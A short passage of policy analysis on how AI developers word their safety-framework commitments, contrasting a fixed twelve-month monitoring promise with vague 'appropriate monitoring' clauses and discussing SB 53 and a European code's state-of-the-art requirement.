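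Developers would have more reason to limit their continuing duties for released models. A developer might promise to monitor a model for only twelve months, rather than for as long as it is available. That seems an acceptable trade, because customers can plan around a fixed year but not around a promise that could end at any time. Williams and Freund defend version 3.0 on similar grounds, saying they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep.

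Vague promises are a more serious problem. A developer could replace a specific test with "appropriate monitoring", and the clause would preserve a promise that required very little. SB 53 would not prevent this, but the European code's state-of-the-art requirement might, because it limits what a framework can contain, however much notice the developer gives.
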